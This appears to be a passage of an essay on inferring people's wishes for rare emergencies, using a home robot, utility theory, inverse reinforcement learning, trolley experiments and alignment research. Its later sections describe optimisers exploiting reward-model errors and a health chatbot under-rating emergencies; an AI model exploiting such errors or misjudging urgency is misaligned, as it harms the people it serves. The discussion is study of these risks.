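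Surveys can avoid this by telling people the risk, but Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) point out in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* that the answers often vary too little with the size of the risk. Suppose someone would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk and $60 to remove a risk ten times as large. The first answer implies that preventing the event is worth $5 million, and the second implies $600,000. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues suggest that the risks in these surveys may be too small to mean much to people.

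Even a perfect estimate would apply only to small changes in risk. The Big Questions' *The Value of Life* (2020), a post on an economics blog, derives the value for a person deciding whether to buy a net that would prevent a fatal fall. Let U(W) be the person's utility at wealth W, and set the utility of death at zero. If the probability of falling is p, expected utility without the net is (1 − p) × U(W). Buying the net at price C guarantees survival with utility U(W − C), which is approximately U(W) − C × U′(W), where U′(W) is the utility of one extra dollar. The most the person would pay is the price that makes the two equal:

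C = p × U(W) / U′(W)

The value of a statistical life is U(W)/U′(W). The approximation treats every dollar given up as equally important, which is reasonable if C is a small part of the person's wealth. When p is large, the formula can give an amount greater than the person's wealth, and giving up the last thousand dollars hurts far more than giving up the first.

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) uses a utility function that makes the difference easy to calculate. The function includes a minimum level of consumption below which a person dies. With Weitzman's illustrative numbers, the value of a statistical life is 100 times a year's consumption. The table shows how much of one year's consumption a person would give up to remove different risks of death.

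| Risk of death removed | Payment by the simple formula | Payment by the full utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000% | 91% |
| Certain death | 10,000% | 99% |

The two columns agree for the smallest risk but differ for larger ones. The full function also implies that no increase in consumption would persuade this person to accept a risk of death above 1 in 101. When death is nearly certain, then, the amount people would pay to escape the risk is very different from the amount they would accept to run it. *Valuing Life* likewise treats certain death as different in kind from a small risk, and notes that society disapproves of suicide but generally accepts people's decisions to drive compact cars when larger ones are safer.

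The last column of the table depends on the assumed shape of the utility function. If every unit of consumption were equally valuable, the person would still pay 1% to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, but would give up everything, rather than half, to remove a 1 in 100 risk. An observer can't determine which shape is right from purchases of smoke alarms.

### Losses nobody has observed

Weitzman mainly asks how much society should spend now to guard against a small chance that climate change destroys most of what people value. His argument shows how strongly a conclusion can depend on the utility of outcomes that nobody has observed.

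Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, researchers have to estimate its width from limited data. Since the curve may be wider than it looks, they should give extreme outcomes a higher probability than the best-fitting curve does. More data helps least with these outcomes because they rarely appear in it. In Weitzman's model, as disasters get larger, their probability falls relatively slowly, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises much faster. Without a lower limit on consumption, the expected value of an extra unit in the future is therefore infinite, however much data researchers have. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

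Weitzman assumes a floor for consumption to get a finite answer. The floor depends on something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. If this value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of present consumption; if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%. He says that nobody knows the right number.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that consumption falls to the floor, and that otherwise the future resembles the present. In Weitzman's function, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is today if the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and about a million times as much if it is 0.1%. Leaving discounting aside, society should give up about 2 units today for one guaranteed unit in the future with the 1% floor, but about 101 units with the 0.1% floor. The best policy could therefore be completely different under the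 two assumptions, even though both imply the same value for an extra unit near present levels of consumption.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that a utility function in which ruin is infinitely bad has absurd consequences. Under such a function, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 10^−1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

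He also notes that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies. If nothing can be done about the worst outcomes, they don't affect which policy is best, however bad they are. In historical data on collapses in consumption, extreme losses didn't appear common enough for the theorem to apply.

Nordhaus seems right to reject the infinity, but Weitzman had anticipated this part of the reply. He argued that a finite limit merely replaces infinity with a number that depends heavily on where one sets the limit. People's tolerance of tiny risks shows that they don't consider ruin infinitely bad, but not how bad they consider it. Each risk they tolerate puts an upper limit only on probability times loss, so it leaves the same ambiguity as the smoke alarm.

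### Learning from uncertain decisions

Choices under uncertainty can reveal more about preferences than choices under certainty. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves this for decisions with two options, using the example of an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one carries a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is carries a loss of 1 − c. A doctor who minimises expected loss will treat the patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the doctor treats patients with a 12% probability and sends home those with an 8% probability, c must lie between 0.08 and 0.12.

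If every patient arrived with a perfect test result, all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can then reliably identify c, even from unlimited decisions. With uncertainty, they show that the following number of decisions is enough to estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more:

log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

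Here p_c measures how densely the cases cluster around the doctor's threshold. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the observer needs 74 decisions if the cases are spread evenly over all probabilities, but about 7,400 if cases near the threshold are a hundred times scarcer. The observer can still infer c if the doctor makes some kinds of mistake, such as looking only at blood pressure and heart rate, but needs more decisions and further assumptions if it isn't clear what the doctor is ignoring.

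This explains why the choice about chest pain was so informative. On the earlier numbers, the resident loses 3 from a visit and values survival at 1,000, so a resident who minimised expected loss would accept a doctor once the danger reached 0.3%. The danger from a cold is far below this. If the robot could watch the resident decide about several complaints with dangers just above and just below 0.3%, it could estimate the value of survival quite well.

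Most of the assumptions behind this result fail in rare emergencies. The theorem requires both the decision maker and the observer to know how likely each case is to be a real emergency, and this assumption removes the ambiguity between belief and value. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that these probabilities are rarely known in practice and point to statistical methods for estimating them from data, but estimating them is hardest when the data contain almost no emergencies.

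The observer also needs to see decisions near the threshold, which is close to zero when one mistake is vastly worse than the other. If survival were worth 100,000 to the resident instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.003% instead of 0.3%. To tell these two values apart, the robot would need to see decisions about dangers with probabilities between those thresholds, and the resident would have to judge those probabilities accurately, which few people could do.

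For the resident on the floor, the most serious problem may be the assumption that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. In the example, the correct decision is to treat everyone having a heart attack. This assumption is reasonable when studying doctors, but a person who rejects all medical rescue would rather not be treated even during a heart attack. The model therefore rules out the blanket-refusal hypothesis before any data are considered.

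Emergency-room staff meet the conditions much better, since they make many borderline decisions and often find out whether they were right. But an observer would learn how doctors weigh the two mistakes, and a given patient may weigh them differently.

Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people minimise expected loss, and acknowledge that real people may not. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) relaxes this assumption. In its model, a person might judge an action by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Suppose a driver faces a 5% chance of a collision, which would be a loss of 100. The expected loss is 5, but the average loss over the worst tenth of outcomes is 50, because collisions make up half of them. An observer who assumed that the driver went by expected loss would wrongly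 infer that a collision was a loss of 1,000, because 5% of 1,000 is 50.

The method can estimate a person's attitude to risk along with the costs. Singh and colleagues tested it on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With a minute of training data per person, the method reproduced driving styles from highly cautious to risk-neutral. It also predicted behaviour better than a model based on expected cost, especially when a collision was possible.

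Singh and colleagues also warn against inferring attitudes to risk by fitting an ordinary utility curve. They cite the calibration theorem, under which a curve that shows even slight caution about moderate losses implies unrealistically extreme caution about large ones. Their method avoids that problem, but it still requires observations of people responding to danger. The drivers in the simulator responded to it continually, whereas someone who buys a smoke alarm may not make another decision about fire for ten years.

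## Conduct in past emergencies and answers to hypothetical questions

Buying a smoke alarm is indirect evidence of what someone would want in a fire. What they did in an earlier fire, or what they say when asked about a hypothetical one, is more direct evidence. If the resident had accepted an ambulance after a bad fall last year, or had told the robot over lunch what to do after a collapse, the robot would have much better evidence than 40 refusals over colds.

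Neither a person's conduct in past emergencies nor their answers to hypothetical questions show exactly what they want. Their conduct also depended on what they believed at the time and how well they coped. They answer hypothetical questions with nothing at stake, so their answers may not match what they would want in a real emergency.

### How little a few emergencies establish

Suppose the resident has been through three emergencies and accepted an ambulance each time. Let q be the probability that the resident would accept one in the next emergency. If the robot starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its estimate after three acceptances is

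(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8

The prior has the same effect as two extra emergencies, one accepted and one refused. The true value of q could be well below 0.8. The posterior probability that q is less than x is x⁴, which equals 0.05 when x is about 0.47, so the robot can be 95% sure only that q is above 0.47. There is still a 6% chance that the resident would refuse more often than not.

| Emergencies, all with the ambulance accepted | Estimate of q | 95% sure that q is above |
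|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 58 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Hardly anyone lives through 58 emergencies. With only three emergencies, the estimate also depends a good deal on the prior. A prior equivalent to two acceptances and two refusals would lower it from 0.80 to 0.71.

Even these figures are generous, because the calculation treats the three emergencies as repeated trials with the same fixed q. A broken hip at 70 and a stroke at 85 are different situations, and the first may change how the person responds to the second. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* provides some evidence that experience matters. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people had to decide whether to let two volunteers receive a painful electric shock or give it to a third volunteer instead. Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third of them switched,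 mostly to spread the pain more fairly. The psychologist Dries Bostyn, who worked on the research, writes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that the first decision was no help in predicting the second. (This is compatible with two-thirds of people choosing the same way twice. If 80% redirected the shock each time, and the first choice had no bearing on the second, 32% would switch.)

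A patient has no similar fairness-based reason to refuse a second ambulance, so the result may not apply directly. But a miserable month in hospital could easily change someone's mind.

Pooling many people's records would give a larger sample but introduce a bias. Someone who refuses treatment for a heart attack may not live to have another emergency, so people who have survived several emergencies are more likely than others to accept help.

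### Reflexes, panic and mistakes

Counting acceptances and refusals assumes that each was a choice. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, writing about the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, describe a system that learns from a video of two pilots flying a plane. Someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. It isn't clear whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values. A philosopher or neuroscientist might try to settle this by studying what happened in the pilot's mind just before the blow, but a learning system has only the video. If its designers use standard software to label the actions, they take a position on the question, probably without noticing.

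Steinhardt and Evans also show how much inferred preferences depend on the errors that a model allows for. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumes that she is rational apart from random slips. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Another model allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never assigns a very high probability to her not caring, even though it uses the same data.

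Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including the person's skill, biases and slips. An observer sees only the behaviour, which the planner and the reward function produce together.

Suppose the resident, conscious after a fall, pushes a paramedic away. The resident may want to be left alone and be acting sensibly, or may badly want to be saved but panic and do the opposite of what would help. The push may also be a reflex unrelated to what the resident wants. All three explanations predict the push. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner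 produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Observing someone in several environments can resolve some of the ambiguities in a reward function, but it doesn't help here, because the theorem applies even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. Whatever the system does, at least one reward function that fits the behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

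Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any such program has to generate the behaviour, and one in which the person just does these things and wants nothing is barely longer than that requires. Reversing an explanation also adds very little length. If a program describes someone who wants to live and pursues that goal with ordinary competence, a couple of extra minus signs turn it into a description of someone who behaves identically but wants to die and gets everything backwards.

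Critics have replied that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, but someone could instead propose a "law" that lists everything that has ever happened. The critics also point out that Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the silly ones. They call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. Human behaviour comes from brains that pursue goals imperfectly, so a description of that process might be the shortest explanation available even if it is very long.

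This seems a fair criticism of the conjecture, but it is weaker against the reversed explanation, which doesn't depend on the conjecture. Behaviour also seems to leave out some information. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. Most of us would call this a bias, but wouldn't say the same of someone who pays more for chocolate that tastes better. A record of purchases shows both effects, but not which one is a mistake.

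When the resident pushes the paramedic away, the robot has to decide whether to treat the push as decisive, and for that it needs to know whether the push was a mistake. We can often predict behaviour without separating wants from errors, but that would be enough only if the robot just had to predict the push.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building a minimal set of them into learning systems. One might be that someone who is choking wants to breathe. Another is the standard assumption that people usually choose better options over worse ones. This assumption makes it possible to infer preferences from everyday behaviour, but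 it is least reliable in emergencies, when people are frightened and have only seconds to decide.

### Decisions under time pressure

Experiments can partly answer how much pressure changes people's choices, and many of the relevant ones use trolley problems. In the basic version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reviews this research and criticises a theory that fast, emotional thinking makes people refuse such sacrifices, while slow reasoning makes them accept.

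In one experiment, participants gave the first answer that came to mind and then answered again after careful thought. They accepted the sacrifice both times in about 74% of cases and rejected it both times in about 10%, so the two answers matched in about five cases out of six. In about 11% of cases, they rejected it at first and then accepted it.

In another experiment, people watched for the number 5 in a stream of digits while they judged the dilemmas. This slowed them down when they accepted a sacrifice, but didn't make them accept less often. Some earlier research had found that people accept fewer sacrifices when hurried. A much larger study, with over 1,400 participants, then found that neither time pressure nor a distracting task affected how often people accepted them.

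These results are mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to infer preferences from hasty decisions. But the participants were safe and hurrying through imaginary problems. Someone whose kitchen is on fire is afraid as well as rushed, and may be in pain or unable to breathe.

### Imagined and real choices about mice

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, put people in a more stressful situation. Students first rated ten hypothetical dilemmas online. One to two weeks later, they came one at a time to a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out. The student could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead, and the timer started immediately after the explanation.

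The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know this. Only 12 said afterwards that they had been certain no shock would come. Their average discomfort rating was 5.34 out of 7, and 59 gave the maximum.

Of the 192 students who faced the real mice, 16% let the timer run out without pressing the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation, and 34% said they wouldn't press it. The reluctance to redirect the shock was thus about twice as common in hypothetical answers as in actual behaviour.

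For a system that serves one person, it matters more whether that person's hypothetical answers predict their own conduct. Each student got a score from 1 to 5 on the ten dilemmas for how acceptable they found sacrificing one to save several. Among the students who only read about the mice, each extra point roughly doubled the odds of saying they would press the button. Among those who faced real mice, each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing it by 1.35, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Students with higher scores did report less doubt and discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they tended to do so sooner.

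Several researchers criticised the study. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) answered four commentaries. Evans and Brandt made the most serious objection, that a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another don't show that the groups differ. When they tested for a difference directly, they didn't find a significant one. Bostyn and Roets accepted the point but added that the direct test was inconclusive, because with 275 students it had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

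Plunkett and Greene reanalysed the data by combining each student's ratings of acting and of doing nothing into a single score. That score had a borderline association with the real choice, but Bostyn and Roets objected that the method wrongly gives the two ratings equal weight. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had already compared imagined and real dilemmas. In one of their experiments, participants' decisions affected which children received donated meals. Bostyn and Roets replied that withholding a benefit from distant children is very different from hurting an animal in the same room.

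Quinlan and Cohen object that the mouse study treats doing nothing as a principled refusal to cause harm, when people can reach the same choice by different reasoning or by mistake. A student who spent 20 seconds undecided and never pressed the only button would look exactly like one who refused on principle. This is the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

The gap between 34% and 16% is harder to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. The students in the laboratory had real mice in front of them, a running clock and an experimenter in the room, and any of these could have affected them. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge situations they have never experienced, or may answer hypothetical questions in ways that make them look good. They cite *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), in which people were more willing to harm others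 for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. In both studies, hypothetical answers overstated people's reluctance to cause harm.

Another possible reason is that a written scenario states the relevant facts, while people in a real emergency have to work them out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a similar argument about language models in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026). They doubt that a model's answers about short, tidy scenarios show how it would act as an agent that has to find the important facts among emails, chats and files.

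### Later evidence on prediction

Later studies suggest that hypothetical answers predict real choices, though not very well. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, which used real shocks and human victims, found that answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately predict" what people did. Bostyn calls the connection "very modest" in his own account.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier and showed them a trolley heading for bags of money. Each bag stood for another participant's $1 bonus, which the trolley would destroy. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the old problems were more likely to minimise lost bonuses in the new ones. This link was weaker for people who had pulled the lever when it saved nobody or made things worse. As Dickinson acknowledges, the stakes were low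 and far from those of an emergency.

The mouse study therefore probably missed a weak connection. A system could reasonably treat someone's hypothetical answers as some evidence of how they would act, but relying on them alone would be unwise.

All of these experiments test whether hypothetical answers predict a person's own conduct, but a system wouldn't always use the answers that way. A resident who says "call an ambulance if I collapse" is telling someone else what to do when the resident can't act, so the answer doesn't have to predict the resident's behaviour. Advance directives are instructions of this kind, though they have problems of their own. The trolley experiments also concern harm to others, and people may understand their wishes about their own bodies better than they can predict their behaviour towards a mouse. The poor predictions are therefore a weaker objection to asking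 people what they want than they first appear.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online survey, is probably the best-known large collection of hypothetical emergency choices. It showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and asked which of two groups the car should spare. The groups differed in features such as age, number and whether they were crossing the road legally. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results from about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. On average, respondents preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

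Because the survey varied these features across so many decisions, it can show how much each one affected the average answer and how those averages differed between countries. This is useful for learning what the public would say about a proposed rule for cars, but it shows much less about what the same people would do at the wheel. If each decision were independent, the sampling error on a simple percentage would be less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But in the mouse study, the hypothetical and real answers were 18 points apart, and collecting more hypothetical answers would not close a gap like that. The respondents were also self-selected, so even the averages may not represent their countries.

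The survey is even less informative about the resident, because its respondents chose which strangers would live in scenarios where the outcomes were certain. Someone who would spare two pedestrians rather than one might want every possible treatment after a stroke, or none.

### Showing choices instead of describing preferences

People may also find it hard to put their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with choices between lotteries. Their 267 participants each made 13 choices, then wrote instructions for an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that would choose on their behalf. The participants then made 13 more choices in similar problems, and Ellis and Huang checked the agents' predictions against them.

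| What the agent received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices in two easy problems | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The agents that saw all 13 choices did better than the agents that got participants' written instructions, by a small but statistically significant margin. Two choices from harder problems were enough to match the instructions. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices themselves, so these preferences can be put into words, but participants had trouble doing so. When one agent was better than the other, participants picked the better one only 56% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing.

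For everyday tasks, this is a good argument for showing a system what one does. But for rare emergencies, there are usually no relevant choices to show. The later problems in the experiment closely resembled the earlier ones, whereas a collapse doesn't resemble a cold. In the easy problems, one option was plainly better, so nearly everyone chose it, and seeing two such choices improved the predictions by only three percentage points. The resident's 40 refusals would help even less in predicting what the resident would want in a collapse.

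Having an AI write the instructions wouldn't solve this, because it worked from the same 13 choices. It might help by asking the resident about situations they hadn't thought to mention. But nobody could check the result against later emergencies, as Ellis and Huang did, until one happened.

### When the calm answer and the act conflict

Suppose the resident has said several times over lunch that the robot should never call an ambulance, but then falls, is in severe pain, and shouts for one. Or suppose the resident has always said they would want an ambulance, but after falling tells the robot not to call anybody.

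There are good reasons to favour the calm answer. At lunch, the resident had time to think about the consequences, and the robot could have asked follow-up questions to make sure it understood. A resident lying injured on the floor may be confused or terrified, or may have misunderstood how serious the injury is. People also make plans because they expect to cope badly later. If the resident asked the robot to ignore anything they said in a panic, obeying what they say in a panic would defeat the purpose of the request.

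On the other hand, the calm answer may be a guess about an experience the resident has never had. The students who only read about the mice had time to think, but their answers were a poor guide to what students did when the mice were real. Calm answers can also change for trivial reasons, such as the order of the questions, which affected what people said about their own values in research cited by Armstrong and Mindermann. And someone on the floor knows things they didn't know at lunch, such as how much it hurts and how much they want to live. If this knowledge has changed their mind, treating the new preference as an error would be a mistake.

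AI developers already influence, intentionally or not, whether a model follows a person's choices or their written instructions when the two conflict. In about a quarter of the cases in Ellis and Huang's experiment, the two led to different predictions. When Claude received both, it followed the written instructions in 67% of these cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. Ellis and Huang think this may reflect differences in how the companies train their models. Neither figure shows which source deserves more weight, and Ellis and Huang acknowledge that the person's true preference may be unclear when the two conflict.

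Neither source seems better in every case, because the best choice depends on why they differ. If the resident lashes out by reflex or mistakes a stroke for a dizzy spell, the calm answer should count for more. If the resident understands the danger and clearly asks for help, the robot should call the ambulance despite what the resident said at lunch. A lucid refusal after years of saying yes is harder to judge, though asking again may show whether the resident understands the danger. These comparisons don't help with the resident on the kitchen floor, who is unresponsive and has never talked to the robot about emergencies.

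## How much errors about rare cases matter

A robot that can't tell what its resident would want after a collapse may still be right about nearly everything else. How much this matters depends on how much harm the rare wrong guess does compared with the total harm from small everyday mistakes.

The argument that rare emergencies matter most for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, has four premises. First, training weights cases by how often they occur, while harm depends on how bad each error is. Second, errors concentrate where data are missing. Third, some harms can't be undone, so the system can't learn from them in time. Fourth, cases that are rare for one person stop being rare when a system serves millions of people or searches hard for actions that score highly.

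### A million decisions

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, of which 999,990 are ordinary and ten are emergencies. It gets 0.1% of the ordinary decisions wrong, at a cost of 1 each, and half of the emergencies wrong, at a cost of 10,000 each:

Ordinary harm: 999,990 × 0.001 × 1 ≈ 1,000

Emergency harm: 10 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50,000

The system is right 99.9% of the time, but about 98% of the harm comes from ten emergency decisions. Halving the emergency error rate would prevent 49% of the harm by avoiding two or three errors, compared with 1% for halving the ordinary error rate, which would avoid 500 errors.

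The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Error rate in emergencies | Cost of an emergency error | Harm from emergencies | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 50,000 | 98% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 50% | 100 | 500 | 33% |

If an emergency error does 100 units of harm, emergency errors cause only a third of the total harm, so the conclusion depends on how harmful each one is. It also depends on the system being worse at emergencies than at everyday matters, as the 0.1% row shows.

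When lives are at stake, a mistake can reasonably be counted as 10,000 times as costly as an everyday one. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million, which is 10,000 times the cost of a $1,420 mistake, and most of a home robot's everyday mistakes cost far less than $1,420. For a flooded kitchen, the ratio may be closer to 100.

Training on average reward can account for how serious these errors are. If the reward function gives an emergency error −10,000, the average includes that penalty in full. The imbalance arises earlier, when engineers fit the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a review for statisticians of how developers train language models on human judgements, describes the usual procedure. Engineers find the rewards that best predict the raters' choices, averaged over all comparisons. A choice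 between two ways of declining a dinner invitation therefore counts as much as a choice between two replies to someone having a stroke. Engineers could count the stroke comparison 10,000 times, but it would still be only one example, and the resident's record contains no such examples.

### Do errors concentrate where data are missing?

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* gives a formula for the upper limit on how much worse a reward model can do on rare inputs than on common ones. One term shrinks with the square root of the number of rare examples, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many examples. Another term grows with the difference between how the model processes rare and common inputs. An upper limit doesn't show that large errors actually happen, and the paper reports no experiments.

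A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health advice tool, provides some evidence. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave it 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026), the tool rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026) gives 48% for emergencies overall and 52% for the less typical ones. For example, ChatGPT Health advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. It did well on textbook emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, and on moderately urgent cases.

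This pattern fits the premise only loosely. The lead researcher, Ashwin Ramaswamy, said the tool struggled where the danger wasn't immediately obvious. Such cases aren't necessarily rare. The researchers submitted their paper eight days after the tool's launch in January 2026, so the results describe its first version. OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect typical use and that it keeps updating the model.

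When a system lacks data, its error rate depends on what it assumes instead. If the robot's starting odds of 19 to 1 that the resident wants to be saved are right, it will be wrong 5% of the time when it acts on them. That is 50 times the ordinary error rate of 0.1% in the example, but a tenth of the 50% assumed for emergencies.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment

Missing data would matter less if the system could learn from its mistakes. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when this works. In a low-stakes situation, no small number of decisions matters much, only average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

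Christiano makes this precise by comparing the system with an aligned one, which does what people want at every step. The goal is to keep the total shortfall within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

Here T is the number of decisions, and k is the number that pass before engineers can retrain the system on what it has just done. A single decision can matter by at most ρ, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The total shortfall is the sum of the differences made by replacing the system's decisions with the aligned system's, one at a time. Standard theorems about learning from a stream of data show that this sum grows only with √T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. The theorems require a convex loss function, which neural networks don't have, but Christiano argues informally that something similar should hold for them.

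Suppose T is a million and k is 10, and ignore the constant. If no wrong decision can lose more than 1, the bound is 10,000, or 1% of what the system could lose by getting every decision wrong. If one wrong decision can lose 10,000, the bound is 100 million. In the worked example, the system would lose only about 1.1 million by getting every decision wrong, so the guarantee is worthless.

Christiano therefore separates low-stakes alignment from the problem of handling catastrophes, and starts with the low-stakes problem because it is easier to define. He argues that the main difficulty there is finding a good training objective. When the stakes are high, the system must also correctly handle cases it has never encountered. A later section covers formal models of avoiding catastrophe.

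A manufacturer with thousands of robots could learn facts from one resident's death and apply them to the other robots. After enough collapses, for example, it would know a good deal about what a stroke looks like from a kitchen doorway. Learning what residents wanted is harder, because a resident who dies when the robot misjudges their wishes can't correct it, and a correction would come too late to help them anyway. A manufacturer that relied on customers' complaints would also learn mainly about unwanted rescues, because people whom the robot wrongly leaves to die can't complain.

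### Rare cases at scale

Developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, then deploy them to answer billions a day. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query would probably not show up in a test of 1,000, but it would happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests. They measure the probability that each query makes the model misbehave, rather than running the query once and recording the result. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities rise regularly as the number of queries grows, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten on a transformed scale and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000,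 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, in his talk *Low probability estimation*, worries mainly that rare failures can become much more likely when conditions change. His group also wants estimates for failures too rare to find by testing. The group's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs only if 20 features inside a model are active at once. If each is independently active 1% of the time, the probability is 1 in 10⁴⁰. No practical amount of sampling would reveal that, but someone who understood the model's internals could calculate it. When the group wrote this, its methods had not yet beaten good sampling techniques.

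Both approaches work only if testers can recognise a failure. Jones and colleagues can check whether an answer about making chlorine gas mentions bleach. But nobody can tell whether the robot was right to call an ambulance without knowing what the resident wanted, so testers can't measure how often it misjudges such wishes.

Scale increases the number of emergencies, but it also supplies the missing data about them, at least for knowledge that carries over from one person to another. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people every week, showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A crisis that each user may face once in a lifetime is then an everyday event for the company, which can study it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive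 conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

### How optimisation moves behaviour into thin data

A reward model can predict raters' choices very well and still be a bad thing to maximise. Liu and colleagues explain that the optimised system chooses whatever the reward model scores highest, including acts it mistakenly scores too high. As training continues, the system produces more outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, and the reward model's accuracy on that data does not guarantee that it will score these outputs correctly.

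Suppose a reward model scores familiar plans correctly, between 0 and 10. One plan in 1,000 is unfamiliar and disastrous, and the model gives these plans random scores between 0 and 20. A system that picks the highest-scoring of ten plans will choose a disastrous one less than 1% of the time. If it picks from 10,000 plans, with disastrous ones just as rare, about ten will be disastrous, and more than 99% of the time at least one of them will score above 10 and be chosen.

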